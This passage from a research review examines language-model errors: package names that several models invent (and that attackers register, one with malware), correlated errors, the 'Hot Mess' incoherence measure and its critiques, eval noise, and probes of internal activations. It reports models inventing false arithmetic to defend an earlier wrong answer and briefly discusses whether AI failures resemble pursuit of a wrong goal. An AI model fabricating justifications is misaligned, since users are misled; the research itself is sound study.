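The shared names make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered a shared name could reach users of all five models. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

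Churilov's results show that a model can invent the same name in response to different prompts. About 935 of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies contained an invented package, but those replies included only 605 different invented names. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the results don't show whether a model would repeat a name if it received the same prompt again.

Taking one sample per prompt also makes the models' errors look less similar than they are. Churilov measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of names both invented by the number at least one invented. The overlap averaged 22% and was highest, at 34%, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. If two models each have a 50% chance of inventing a certain name in response to a prompt, then in one run each, both will invent it 25% of the time and at least one will invent it 75% of the time. Over many such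 names, the measured overlap would be only a third, even though the two models have identical tendencies.

The effect is larger for five models. If each had a 50% chance of inventing a particular name in response to a single prompt, all five would do so only about 3% of the time. More samples would therefore probably reveal more shared names than the 104 found.

Models from the same developer didn't necessarily make the same errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overlap of 18%, one of the lowest. Spracklen and colleagues also found that related models mostly invented different names, although the models had presumably learned from similar text.

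### Why models invent the same names

Five models would almost never invent the same package name by chance, because so many names are possible. Something the models have in common must make the name they share likely. Churilov suggests two explanations. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, which all the models then learn. Or the models may learn how developers usually name packages and apply that convention to packages that don't follow it.

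In the first case, the model has learned something false from its training text. In the second, it is guessing, and other models make the same guess because they have learned the same conventions. Several models might all guess that an obscure French novelist was born in Paris, for example, so agreement between models doesn't show which kind of error occurred.

Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit (a single character added, removed or replaced) away from the name of a registered package. These 54 account for 58% of the shared names' mentions. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 13% of all the invented Python names in their study were within two edits of a real one. The registry has grown since then, so more names are now close to a real one by chance, but the difference is large enough to suggest that models agree most often on slight variations of real names.

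Out-of-date training text explains very few of the invented names. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the invented Python names had belonged to packages that PyPI had since removed, while 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages.

The prompts may explain some of the agreement. Llama 2 wrote about half of the tasks from descriptions of real packages, and some of these tasks name a library to use, such as "the 'limiter' library". If Llama 2 got a name wrong, all five models could have copied the mistake. Churilov found that invented names were more common for the tasks Llama 2 wrote (4.8–5.4% of mentions) than for real programmers' questions (2.3–3.1%). Checking whether each of the 104 names appears in a prompt would show how much copying matters.

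Some shared inventions may not be errors. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted 26 Python names as shared inventions, but these were correct import statements, which is why all five models had produced them. The fourth version removes the common cases, and Churilov thinks most of the remaining miscounted names are ones that few models produce.

#### Evidence from Rust

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, studied code in Rust, whose packages are called crates. About 45% of the crate names that seemed invented were real names for parts of Rust's standard library or of an existing crate, which the models had treated as separate crates. More than one model produced 55% of these misused names, compared with 25% of the made-up names. One would expect this difference if the agreement between models came from shared training text.

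Some invented names may also come from other programming languages and systems. Among the remaining inventions that appeared more than ten times, 38.9% matched names used elsewhere, such as queryparser from Python and winuser from Windows. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models transfer names between languages. But npm alone has more than four million packages, so even a randomly chosen plausible name might match something. Testing made-up names of the same style would show how many matches to expect by chance.

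The Rust counts also seem to include mistakes in extracting the names. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" crates, including tu32 and thashset, are ordinary Rust types with an extra "t" in front. The extraction program probably misread "\t", a common code for a tab character. Such a mistake could affect every model's output and look like an error the models share.

Changing the temperature had little effect on how often the models referred to crates that don't exist. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate stayed at about 21% from temperature 0 to 5. This suggests that randomness isn't the main cause of these errors, although the models could still have invented different crates at different temperatures.

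#### When the prompt contains the false name

Dasu and colleagues designed 270 programming requests to be impossible to satisfy and gave them to 17 open models. Some asked for an algorithm that can't exist, and others told the model to use a made-up package. Each model answered each request once, and all but one model used greedy decoding. The models wrote unfounded code in response to 54% of the requests.

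The prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the model explained 15%. If each prompt had fooled either every model or none, the prompt would have explained 100%. With 17 answers per prompt, chance alone would make the prompt appear to explain about 6%, so most of the 34% is probably a real effect. The rest of the variation includes prompts that are difficult only for particular models and any random differences between runs. Separating the two would take more than one answer from each model to each prompt.

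Thirty-three requests, including ten of the 12 that named a made-up npm package, fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. This is strong evidence that the models share a weakness, but not that they would have invented the same names themselves, because the prompts supplied the names. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases "induced" hallucinations, and calls them "natural" when the model comes up with the name. The 34% covers all 270 requests, including those about impossible algorithms, so it doesn't measure how much the prompt matters for packages alone.

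The models wrote unfounded code for only 14% of requests that misspelled a real package's name, compared with 94% of requests for made-up npm packages. Misspellings may have been easier to detect because the correct names were familiar. Plausible new names had no familiar counterpart, and the models tended to write code as if those packages existed.

### Agreement on other kinds of questions

Models also share errors outside programming. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options and the models chose randomly among the three wrong ones, they would agree only a third of the time.

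Models with the same developer or a similar design tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. Shared training text could explain this, but so could questions with one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. The most accurate models get the easy questions right, so questions of these two kinds would make up a larger share of their errors.

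The 60% figure is consistent with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found between two models' repeated errors, because the 9.6% figure also counted questions that the second model got right. Their questions were also open-ended, which allows many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice test.

### Whether newer models mostly make one-off errors

Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) conclude in *WildCode Revisited* that newer models tend to invent "one-off packages" and don't share a single invented name. They gave five newer models prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The models invented 21 different JavaScript packages, and each name appeared only once. The Python results are unusable as printed, because they give 47 as the number of different invented names but 132 as the number that appeared only once.

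One-off names weren't new, either. In the original conversations, mostly with GPT-3.5, 210 of the 285 invented Python names (74%) also appeared only once.

The JavaScript result is compatible with Churilov's, since only 16 of the 104 shared names were JavaScript packages. A small sample would also make shared names look rarer. Churilov's shared names appeared an average of 26 times in about 200,000 replies, and a name that frequent would appear more than once in only about 14% of random samples of 5,000 of those replies. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also used only prompts that had previously led to insecure code, and those prompts may not be typical.

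A model can invent the same package every time it receives a particular prompt, yet the package's name may appear only once in a collection of different prompts if only one user asks for that program. Researchers have to run each prompt several times to find out whether the error repeats. Spracklen and colleagues did this, but with models that are now more than two years old.

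## Splitting error into a consistent part and a variable part

By running each prompt many times, researchers can split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. Statisticians usually make this split by retraining a prediction method on new data. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead kept each model fixed and asked it the same questions many times.

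### The calculation for one question

Suppose a question has three options and A is right. We can write an attempt as three numbers, with 1 for the option the model picks and 0 for the others, so that A is (1, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0). The squared error of an attempt is the sum of its squared differences from the right answer. This is 0 for A and 1 + 1 = 2 for B or C. Over many attempts, the average error splits exactly into two parts:

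error = bias² + variance

Squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average.

A model that always picks B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0), so its error of 2 is all bias. A model that picks at random is wrong two thirds of the time, which gives an average error of 4/3. Its average answer is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so bias² is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3, and the other 2/3 is variance.

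Hägele and colleagues divide variance by total error and call the result error-incoherence. For a whole test, they add up the variances and the errors of all the questions before dividing. The model that always picks B scores 0. The guessing model scores 0.5 with any number of options, because the average of endless guesses still differs from the right answer, and that difference counts as bias, which makes up the other half of the error. Error-incoherence is therefore not the share of errors due to noise, which would be 1 for the guessing model because chance alone decides when it is wrong.

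With squared error, the variance equals the chance that two attempts at the same question give different answers, and the total error equals the average number of wrong answers in two attempts. If a model is never right, its total error is 2. The variance is a probability and can't exceed 1, so it can make up at most half of that error, however much the model's answers vary.

For multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic version. The error of an attempt is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the right option. An attempt that picks B gives A a probability of zero, which would make the error infinite, so they replace zero with about 10^−12. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that if the model names one option per attempt, the score is roughly

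(1 − share of the most common answer) / (1 − share of the right answer)

The two versions can give very different scores for the same answers:

| Pattern | A (right) | B | C | Score, squared error | Score, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Two wrong options, equally often | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
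| Wrong option slightly ahead | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Usually right | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The fourth row has the same probabilities as the first example about the Aldermere bridge. The model in the last row, which nearly always gives the right answer, has the highest scores.

The score also depends on the answer format. Hägele and colleagues asked the commercial models to state a probability for each option instead of picking one. If a model knows nothing about a question with three options and gives each a probability of one third every time, its answers never vary, and it scores 0 on both versions. If the same model has to pick one option and does so at random, it scores 0.5 on one version and 0.94 on the other. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with both formats, but readers can't tell much about what a model knows from its score alone.

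### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all of which are reasoning models from 2025. The questions came from GPQA and MMLU, and each model answered every question at least 30 times.

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. For Qwen3, it rose with reasoning length almost identically at every model size, even though the larger models were more accurate. They found the same trend on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, where they measured length by the number of actions a model took.

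The models also got more questions wrong in the groups with longer reasoning, but lower accuracy alone wouldn't raise the score. If a question has only two options, the squared-error score equals the success rate, so it falls as the question gets harder. The rise therefore means that wrong answers vary more between attempts after long reasoning than after short reasoning.

To compare model sizes, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models got larger. On the hardest ones, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hardest questions. Results were similar on GPQA and for the Gemma 3 models, but for Llama 3, error-incoherence didn't rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

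The result for easy questions agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that repeated errors make up a growing share of errors as models get larger. Mistakes in the answer key may be part of the reason. Hägele and colleagues assume that the key is always right. When the key is wrong, a model that knows the answer is marked wrong every time, which adds to the measured bias. Suppose the key is wrong for two out of 100 easy questions. If a small model also makes eight random errors, two of its ten marked errors come from the key. If a large model makes only one random error, two of its three do. The large model's errors would look much more consistent, even though it hadn't learned anything false.

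Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question, which rules out differences in question difficulty. They split each question's attempts at the median length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves.

This still doesn't show that long reasoning makes answers vary, because a model may write more on the attempts where it goes back and forth between options. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is better evidence about cause because the researchers set the budget, and it suggests that extra reasoning doesn't generally make errors more variable.

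### What changed between attempts

For the 30 attempts at each GPQA and MMLU question, Hägele and colleagues placed ten different sets of example questions before the question and took three samples with each set. The variance across attempts therefore combines the effects of resampling and of changing the prompt.

Suppose a model uses greedy decoding and answers 1913 after five of the sets and 1931 after the other five. Repeating any one prompt exactly would always give the same answer, so the variance under repetition would be zero, but the variance across the ten sets would be 0.5.

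Hägele and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on GPQA by counting how many questions had at least one changed answer. To measure the effect of the examples, they took the most common of the three answers for each set of examples and checked whether it differed between sets. Three samples are too few for this. If a model picks the right one of two options 80% of the time regardless of the examples, the most common of three answers will be wrong about 10% of the time. With ten sets, about two thirds of such questions would show a change, even though the examples had no effect.

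Changes to the prompt probably don't explain the whole trend. For questions about how a model would react to situations such as being switched off, Hägele and colleagues resampled answers without changing the prompt. Longer reasoning was still generally associated with higher error-incoherence, although the results were noisier.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) uses a design that can measure the effect of wording more directly. It tests whether a model's probability estimates fit together, so it doesn't need an answer key. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of a cold winter, a 60% chance that a bridge will close if the winter is cold, and a 20% chance that it will close otherwise. These estimates imply a 40% chance of closure. If the model's direct estimate of closure is 55%, the gap is 15 points.

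The test words some questions in three ways, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". Gaps of 14, 15 and 16 points would suggest a persistent inconsistency, while gaps of 15, −12 and −3 would average zero and suggest wording noise. But if a model answers each wording only once, the spread will also include any effect of random sampling.

### Criticisms of the paper

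Critics have objected to the word "incoherence", to the claims about model size and to the explanation for the effect of long reasoning. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the term is misleading because the score describes only the make-up of a model's errors, not how often it makes them. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent although it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In the comments on the post, one of the paper's co-authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

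RobertM also objects to the emphasis on larger models being more incoherent. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the other. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that incoherence clearly increases with size or intelligence in two of the paper's three main comparisons. In one of those two, people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence or coherence. In the other, the researchers trained models with at most 5 million parameters to imitate a method for minimising a mathematical function. Neither tests how language models answer questions. For questions with right answers, the evidence remains mixed. According to the paper's abstract, the effect of size depends on the experiment.

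Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM considers this conclusion unjustified.

Models can make more mistakes on harder tasks without their mistakes becoming more variable, since a hard question might have one plausible wrong option that a model picks every time. This is an objection to one commenter on RobertM's post, who called the main finding trivial because models naturally make more mistakes on harder tasks. Hägele and colleagues themselves, however, call the link with difficulty "perhaps unsurprising".

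*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why errors vary more in long attempts at a question than in short attempts at the same question. Longer reasoning may be able to make a plausible case for more of the options, in which case the extra variation would come from the question rather than the model. The critique disputes only the conclusion about models. It accepts that longer reasoning and variable errors go together, so a user would still have more reason to rerun the prompt after a long answer.

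*An Investigation of Model Coherence* objects to the logarithmic version of the score. When the model's most common answer is right, the bias almost disappears and the score is about 1, whether the model is wrong in 1 of 30 attempts or in 14.

The logarithmic score also doesn't reflect how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model gives 1931, the right year, in 55% of attempts. In the other 45%, it might always give 1913, which would suggest a stable mechanism such as sources that swap the digits, or it might give 45 different wrong years, each in 1% of attempts. The logarithmic score is about 1 in both cases, while the squared-error scores are 0.55 and 0.77. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with squared error, so this limitation casts more doubt on the size of the scores than on the direction of the trends.

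### Averaging and voting

If an error comes only from random variation between attempts, combining many attempts should remove it. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini, collecting 320 answers to each GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. They averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers, a method called ensembling. Variance fell in proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same.

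This result follows mathematically if the attempts are independent. For the model that guesses among three options, averaging 32 attempts cuts the variance from 0.67 to 0.02 but leaves bias² at 0.67. The total error falls by almost half because the averaged answer is close to one third for each option, even though averaging adds no information about which option is correct.

Someone who needs a single answer can use majority voting, which takes the most common answer from several attempts. Voting helps if the right answer is the most likely one and does harm if a wrong answer is. The table shows the chance that a vote between two options gives the right answer:

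| Success rate of one attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

If half of a test's questions are of each kind, accuracy stays at 50% however many attempts the vote includes. The answers become much more consistent, but half of them become consistently wrong. With more than two options, the right answer only needs to be the most common. If the model gives it 40% of the time, it will win with enough attempts when two wrong answers each appear 30% of the time, but not when they appear 50% and 10% of the time.

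A third version of the decomposition scores answers only as right or wrong, and in this version variance can reduce the error. Bias is 1 if the most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Variance is the share of attempts that give any other answer. If the model chooses between two dates and gives the wrong one 60% of the time, bias is 1, variance is 0.4 and the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Variance reduces the error here because every other answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues don't calculate error-incoherence for this version, because variance adds to the error on some questions and subtracts from it on others.

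Voting over repeated answers to the same prompt can show whether an error arose by chance in one sample or is the model's most common answer. But a falsehood the model learned and a guess it makes more often than any other would both win the vote given enough samples, so voting can't distinguish between them.

An answer can win a vote by chance. If a model guesses evenly among 365 dates, some date will come first in 25 attempts, but repeating the whole vote would reveal the accident because a different date would probably win. Near-ties are harder to settle. If the right answer leads by 51% to 49%, a vote needs about 6,800 attempts to have a 95% chance of choosing it.

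The attempts also have to differ in whatever causes the error. Suppose one wording makes 1913 the most likely answer, while most other wordings favour the correct date, 1931. Taking a vote over more samples from the first wording will only make 1913 win more reliably, but a vote across wordings could recover 1931.

### Noise in test scores

Repeating a prompt also shows how far a model's score on a whole test depends on chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another test of the same kind might have been easier or harder. The two variances add up:

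total variance = prediction variance + data variance

If p is the success rate on one question, the prediction variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, and the data variance is the variance of p across questions. Suppose two models both score 50%. One has a success rate of 0.5 on every question, so its prediction variance is 0.25 and its data variance is zero. The other is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, so its prediction variance is zero and its data variance is 0.25.

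Dividing prediction variance by total variance gives a score of 1 to a model that guesses at random on every question, whereas squared-error error-incoherence gives it 0.5. But the ratio uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it can't distinguish repeated errors from changing ones.

The balance between the two kinds of noise depends on temperature. Wang compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, and found that data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total was about the same. A lower temperature tends to push success rates towards 0 or 1, so repeated attempts at one question vary less, but success rates vary more between questions. Even with greedy decoding, a small lead on a test may be due to which questions it happens to contain. If two models get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions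 right, the difference is well within chance, even if neither model ever changes an answer.

Researchers can reduce the noise by comparing two models question by question and averaging several answers to each question. Wang gives these figures for typical models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval:

| Method | Smallest difference in score that counts as significant |
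|---|---|
| Compare overall scores, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Compare overall scores, several answers averaged | 8 points |
| Compare problem by problem, one answer each | 8 points |
| Compare problem by problem, several answers averaged | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps so much because prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in such comparisons. On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, data noise was typically less than half as large as prediction noise. On SWE-bench, two versions of a model in training differed by only 1.7 times the standard error. After Wang averaged the results from five consecutive stages of training, the difference was 3.5 times its standard error.

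The same problem arises when researchers compare two wordings of a prompt. If the wordings differ about as much as two typical models do, running each wording once on a test the size of HumanEval would not reliably detect a five-point effect.

Wang also points out that averaging scores leaves a model's expected score unchanged, whereas voting and lowering the temperature can change it. A model that answers each two-option question correctly 60% of the time will score about 85% if a researcher takes the majority vote of 25 attempts, but a user who asks each question once will still get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

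## Evidence from inside the model

Repeated answers show which errors a model tends to make, but not how it produces them. To investigate this, some researchers restart an answer partway through to find which word determined the outcome. Others measure the model's internal activity while it answers, then alter that activity to see whether the answer changes.

### Finding the token that settles an answer

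In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) restarted GPT-3.5 from every point in an answer, whereas ordinary resampling starts each answer from the beginning. At each token, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish each version 30 times. They used a second model to extract the final answers. The results show how the likely final answer changes as the text grows.

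In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At first, the most likely outcome was the right answer, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token, the model named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and from then on almost every continuation gave her as the final answer. In the next step, the model also put her in a film she hadn't appeared in. If it had written "Robin" instead of "Mia" at the 34th token, the likely outcome would have been completely different.

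GPT-3.5 wrote this answer by greedy decoding and gave the wrong name, even though the right one was the most likely final answer at the start. Greedy decoding missed the name of the invented bridge designer, Edith Marsh, in the same way.

Other forks, the points where the choice of one token changes the likely answer, were less obvious. In a physics question with the answer 8.9 m/s², the model wrote a formula that gives this value, but then wrote 9.8 because the digit 9 had a probability of 54% and the digit 8 only 29%. The model may have favoured 9.8 because it is the familiar value, in m/s², for the acceleration due to gravity on Earth. In a maths problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

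Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes of this kind in about 30 answers per task:

| Task | Answers with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice maths problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| Open-ended maths problems (GSM8K) | 27% |
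| Finishing a story | 7% |
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | 0% |

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate. If two final answers are equally likely, the measured share of each will typically be off by about nine percentage points, so the likely outcome can appear to jump when nothing has changed. The method also weights each continuation by its probability, even though likelier continuations already turn up more often, so a few of the 30 may dominate the estimate and make it noisier.

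In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations for each alternative, using 100 multiple-choice questions and two other models. The fluctuations shrank in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as sampling noise should. The remaining pattern was mostly flat or drifted slowly, apart from a few sharp forks. Their analysis of the largest forks, where at least 20 percentage points of probability shifted between answers from one position to the next, included only 21 questions. Single tokens can therefore settle an answer, but most have little effect. The first study probably made answers look more fragile than they are.

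### How one token becomes a confident paragraph

Suppose a user asks for a short history of the Aldermere bridge, which opened in 1931, and the model samples its words at random:

| Step | What the model writes | Probability given the text so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Aldermere bridge opened in | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1913 | 0.50 (1931 has 0.40) |
| 3 | , a year before the First World War. | 0.90 |
| 4 | It soon carried troops to the coast | 0.85 |
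| 5 | and is now more than a century old. | 0.95 |

The options are close in probability only at the second step, when the model picks the date. Once it has written 1913, it continues with what usually follows that date, which makes the war and the troops likely. If it had drawn 1931, it would hardly ever have mentioned either. The model would give 1931 four times in ten if the answer were restarted just before the date, but almost never if it were restarted just after.

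A detector that averages token probabilities over the finished paragraph could also easily miss the model's uncertainty about the date. If the date were one token with a probability of 0.5 and the other 39 tokens each had 0.99, the geometric mean would be 0.97.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether models add falsehoods to support an earlier mistake. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, using greedy decoding. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether a series of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the responses began with "Yes" or "No", so the models gave an answer before writing any reasoning. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%.

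When GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 wasn't prime, it claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 wasn't a factor. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false explanations when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models therefore seem to have made many of these claims because of the answer they had already given, even though they could judge the claims correctly.

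The two percentages may overstate this ability. Every explanation was false, so a model that tends to reject claims would score well without checking anything. Including some true explanations would have shown whether the models could tell them from false ones.

The first mistake has a separate cause. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can't do enough computation before its first token to test whether a large number is prime, so it has to guess. Their test used only prime numbers, but only about one in nine numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. A model that always guesses "No" would usually be right about random numbers in this range but wrong about every number in the test. Error rates stayed similarly high when the temperature was raised to 0.6 or 0.9, which suggests that the model gives the wrong first word a much higher probability than the right one.

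The limit on computation makes an error likely but doesn't determine its details. A model could output "No" on every run, with a different false multiplication as the explanation each time. By the definitions used here, each answer would then contain both a repeated error (the verdict) and a shifting error (the explanation).

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering eliminated the errors about senators and cut those about primes to at most 10% and those about flights to at most 30%. But in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, a mistake in the reasoning led to others. False text from the user can have a similar effect. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes both cases to earlier text that strengthens the model's association with a false answer.

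### A signal for familiar names

The studies discussed so far looked only at text. Researchers look for causes inside a model by examining its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. Each of the model's many layers updates these numbers before passing them on.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared Gemma 2's activations for known and unknown names. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

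One feature was active almost exclusively for known names and another for unknown ones, across all four categories. "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men* activated the first, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title *20 Angry Men* activated the second.

To test whether these features influence answers, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened or removed them while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the smallest model made it decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature also made it decline less often, but the effect was smaller. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about an invented basketball player, Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the "known" feature was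 strengthened.

To strengthen a feature, the researchers added a vector about twice as large as the activations. This shows what the feature can do when exaggerated, but not how often it activates when it shouldn't in normal use. Removing the feature gives better evidence, because it shows that the unaltered model relied on it to decline. The effects were weaker in larger models.

The signal affects whether a model answers, but not which answer it gives. Suppose a model has never learned about the Aldermere bridge, but the name resembles those of famous bridges closely enough to activate the "known" feature. The model will then guess a year instead of declining. Whether it guesses the same year each time depends on how evenly it spreads its probability over the years, so the same internal fault can produce errors that change or errors that repeat.

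The signal also suggests one way a typo could change an answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made later parts of the model draw less on the activations for the name, which normally supply the facts about it. A misspelt name might have the same effect on a smaller scale. This could explain some of the drop in accuracy that Romanou and colleagues found with typos, but only where the typo fell on an important name.

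### Reading the type of error from activations

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, connected activations directly to behaviour under resampling. They asked four models each TriviaQA question 30 times at temperature 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to recognise each pattern from a single greedy answer. The table gives the probes' AUROC scores:

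| Pattern in 30 samples | Probe's score, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| Declines to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The probes could easily predict when a model would give many different answers, but could barely predict when it would keep giving the same wrong one. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that repeated errors resemble right answers internally. The third row is also broader than repeated errors, because it includes questions where the model gives one wrong answer 15 times out of 30, even if some of the other answers are right.

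A high score doesn't show that the probe has found a cause. A model that will give more than ten different answers to a question usually has low confidence in the one it has just given, so the probe may be detecting little more than low confidence. It may also be detecting how obscure the question's topic is, since obscure topics probably produce more varied answers.

For the post-trained Mistral 7B, a probe applied at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.76. A probe applied at the answer itself scored 0.85. Some of the risk of error can therefore be detected before the model samples its first token, though the activations are more informative about a particular answer once the model has produced it.

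Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of question. They took this as evidence that a model can encode the right answer but usually give a wrong one. Other researchers have since studied this mismatch as "hidden knowledge".

Part of the gain comes from how the questions were grouped. In a group where the most common answer is wrong by definition, a majority vote always fails, and any method that sometimes picks a rarer answer will do better. Choosing at random from the 30 answers is a fairer comparison. The experiment also didn't alter any activations, so it shows that a classifier could use the information, but not that the model used it.

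The probes don't seem to detect a general signal of truth. A probe trained on one kind of question rarely did better than a method based on token probabilities when tested on another kind. The exceptions mostly involved similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions.

### Irrelevant sentences with predictable effects

Some mechanisms help determine which wrong answer appears, unlike a name signal. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed one irrelevant sentence before a factual prompt and recorded how the answer changed. The prompts came from ParaRel and covered 39 types of fact, such as the language of a film or the location of a place. Combining 27,600 prompts with 3,900 sentences gave about 106 million cases per model.

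One prompt was "The original language of A Hunting Accident was". These are Llama 3 8B's answers:

| Sentence before the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | English |
| Amilcare Ponchielli plays opera. | Italian |
| Toyota Alphard, produced by Toyota. | Japanese |

Each answer is a language, as the prompt requires, and fits the country that the irrelevant sentence brings to mind. The model seems to combine the right kind of answer with a detail from that sentence, although the answers alone might look like random guesses.

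The extra sentence changed 38% of Llama 3 8B's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 47% to 43%. Shuffling answer options likewise changed many individual answers while average accuracy stayed fairly steady. In about a quarter of cases, the model's new answer had not been among its ten most likely answers without the extra sentence.

To see whether the example was typical, Cheng and colleagues checked 500 answers that the extra sentence had lifted into a model's top three. They judged that 82% drew on something in the sentence, 84% were of the right kind, and 71% met both criteria. Some of these links could be coincidences, since one can often connect a sentence with a country or language after the fact. Pairing the same answers with randomly chosen sentences and judging them again would show how often this happens.

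They also ran a statistical test of whether answers depended on the sentence, but it can't rule out coincidence either. It compares how often an answer appears with its own sentence and with the others, so an answer that appeared only once in the whole sample would get the highest possible score, even if it was a fluke.

The experiments on the model's internals are more convincing. In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, general words such as "languages" had high scores, but specific candidates such as "English" and "Japanese" scored higher in later layers. Information from the prompt and from the irrelevant sentence reached the end of the text by partly separate routes. Both routes were active whichever answer the model gave, and their relative strength determined that answer.

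Cheng and colleagues then blocked one route or the other at two layers, in cases where both kinds of answer were among the top three. When the irrelevant sentence had determined the answer, blocking its route switched 465 of 1,000 answers to one based on the prompt. In the opposite experiment, blocking the prompt's route switched 225 of 1,000 answers to one based on the irrelevant sentence.

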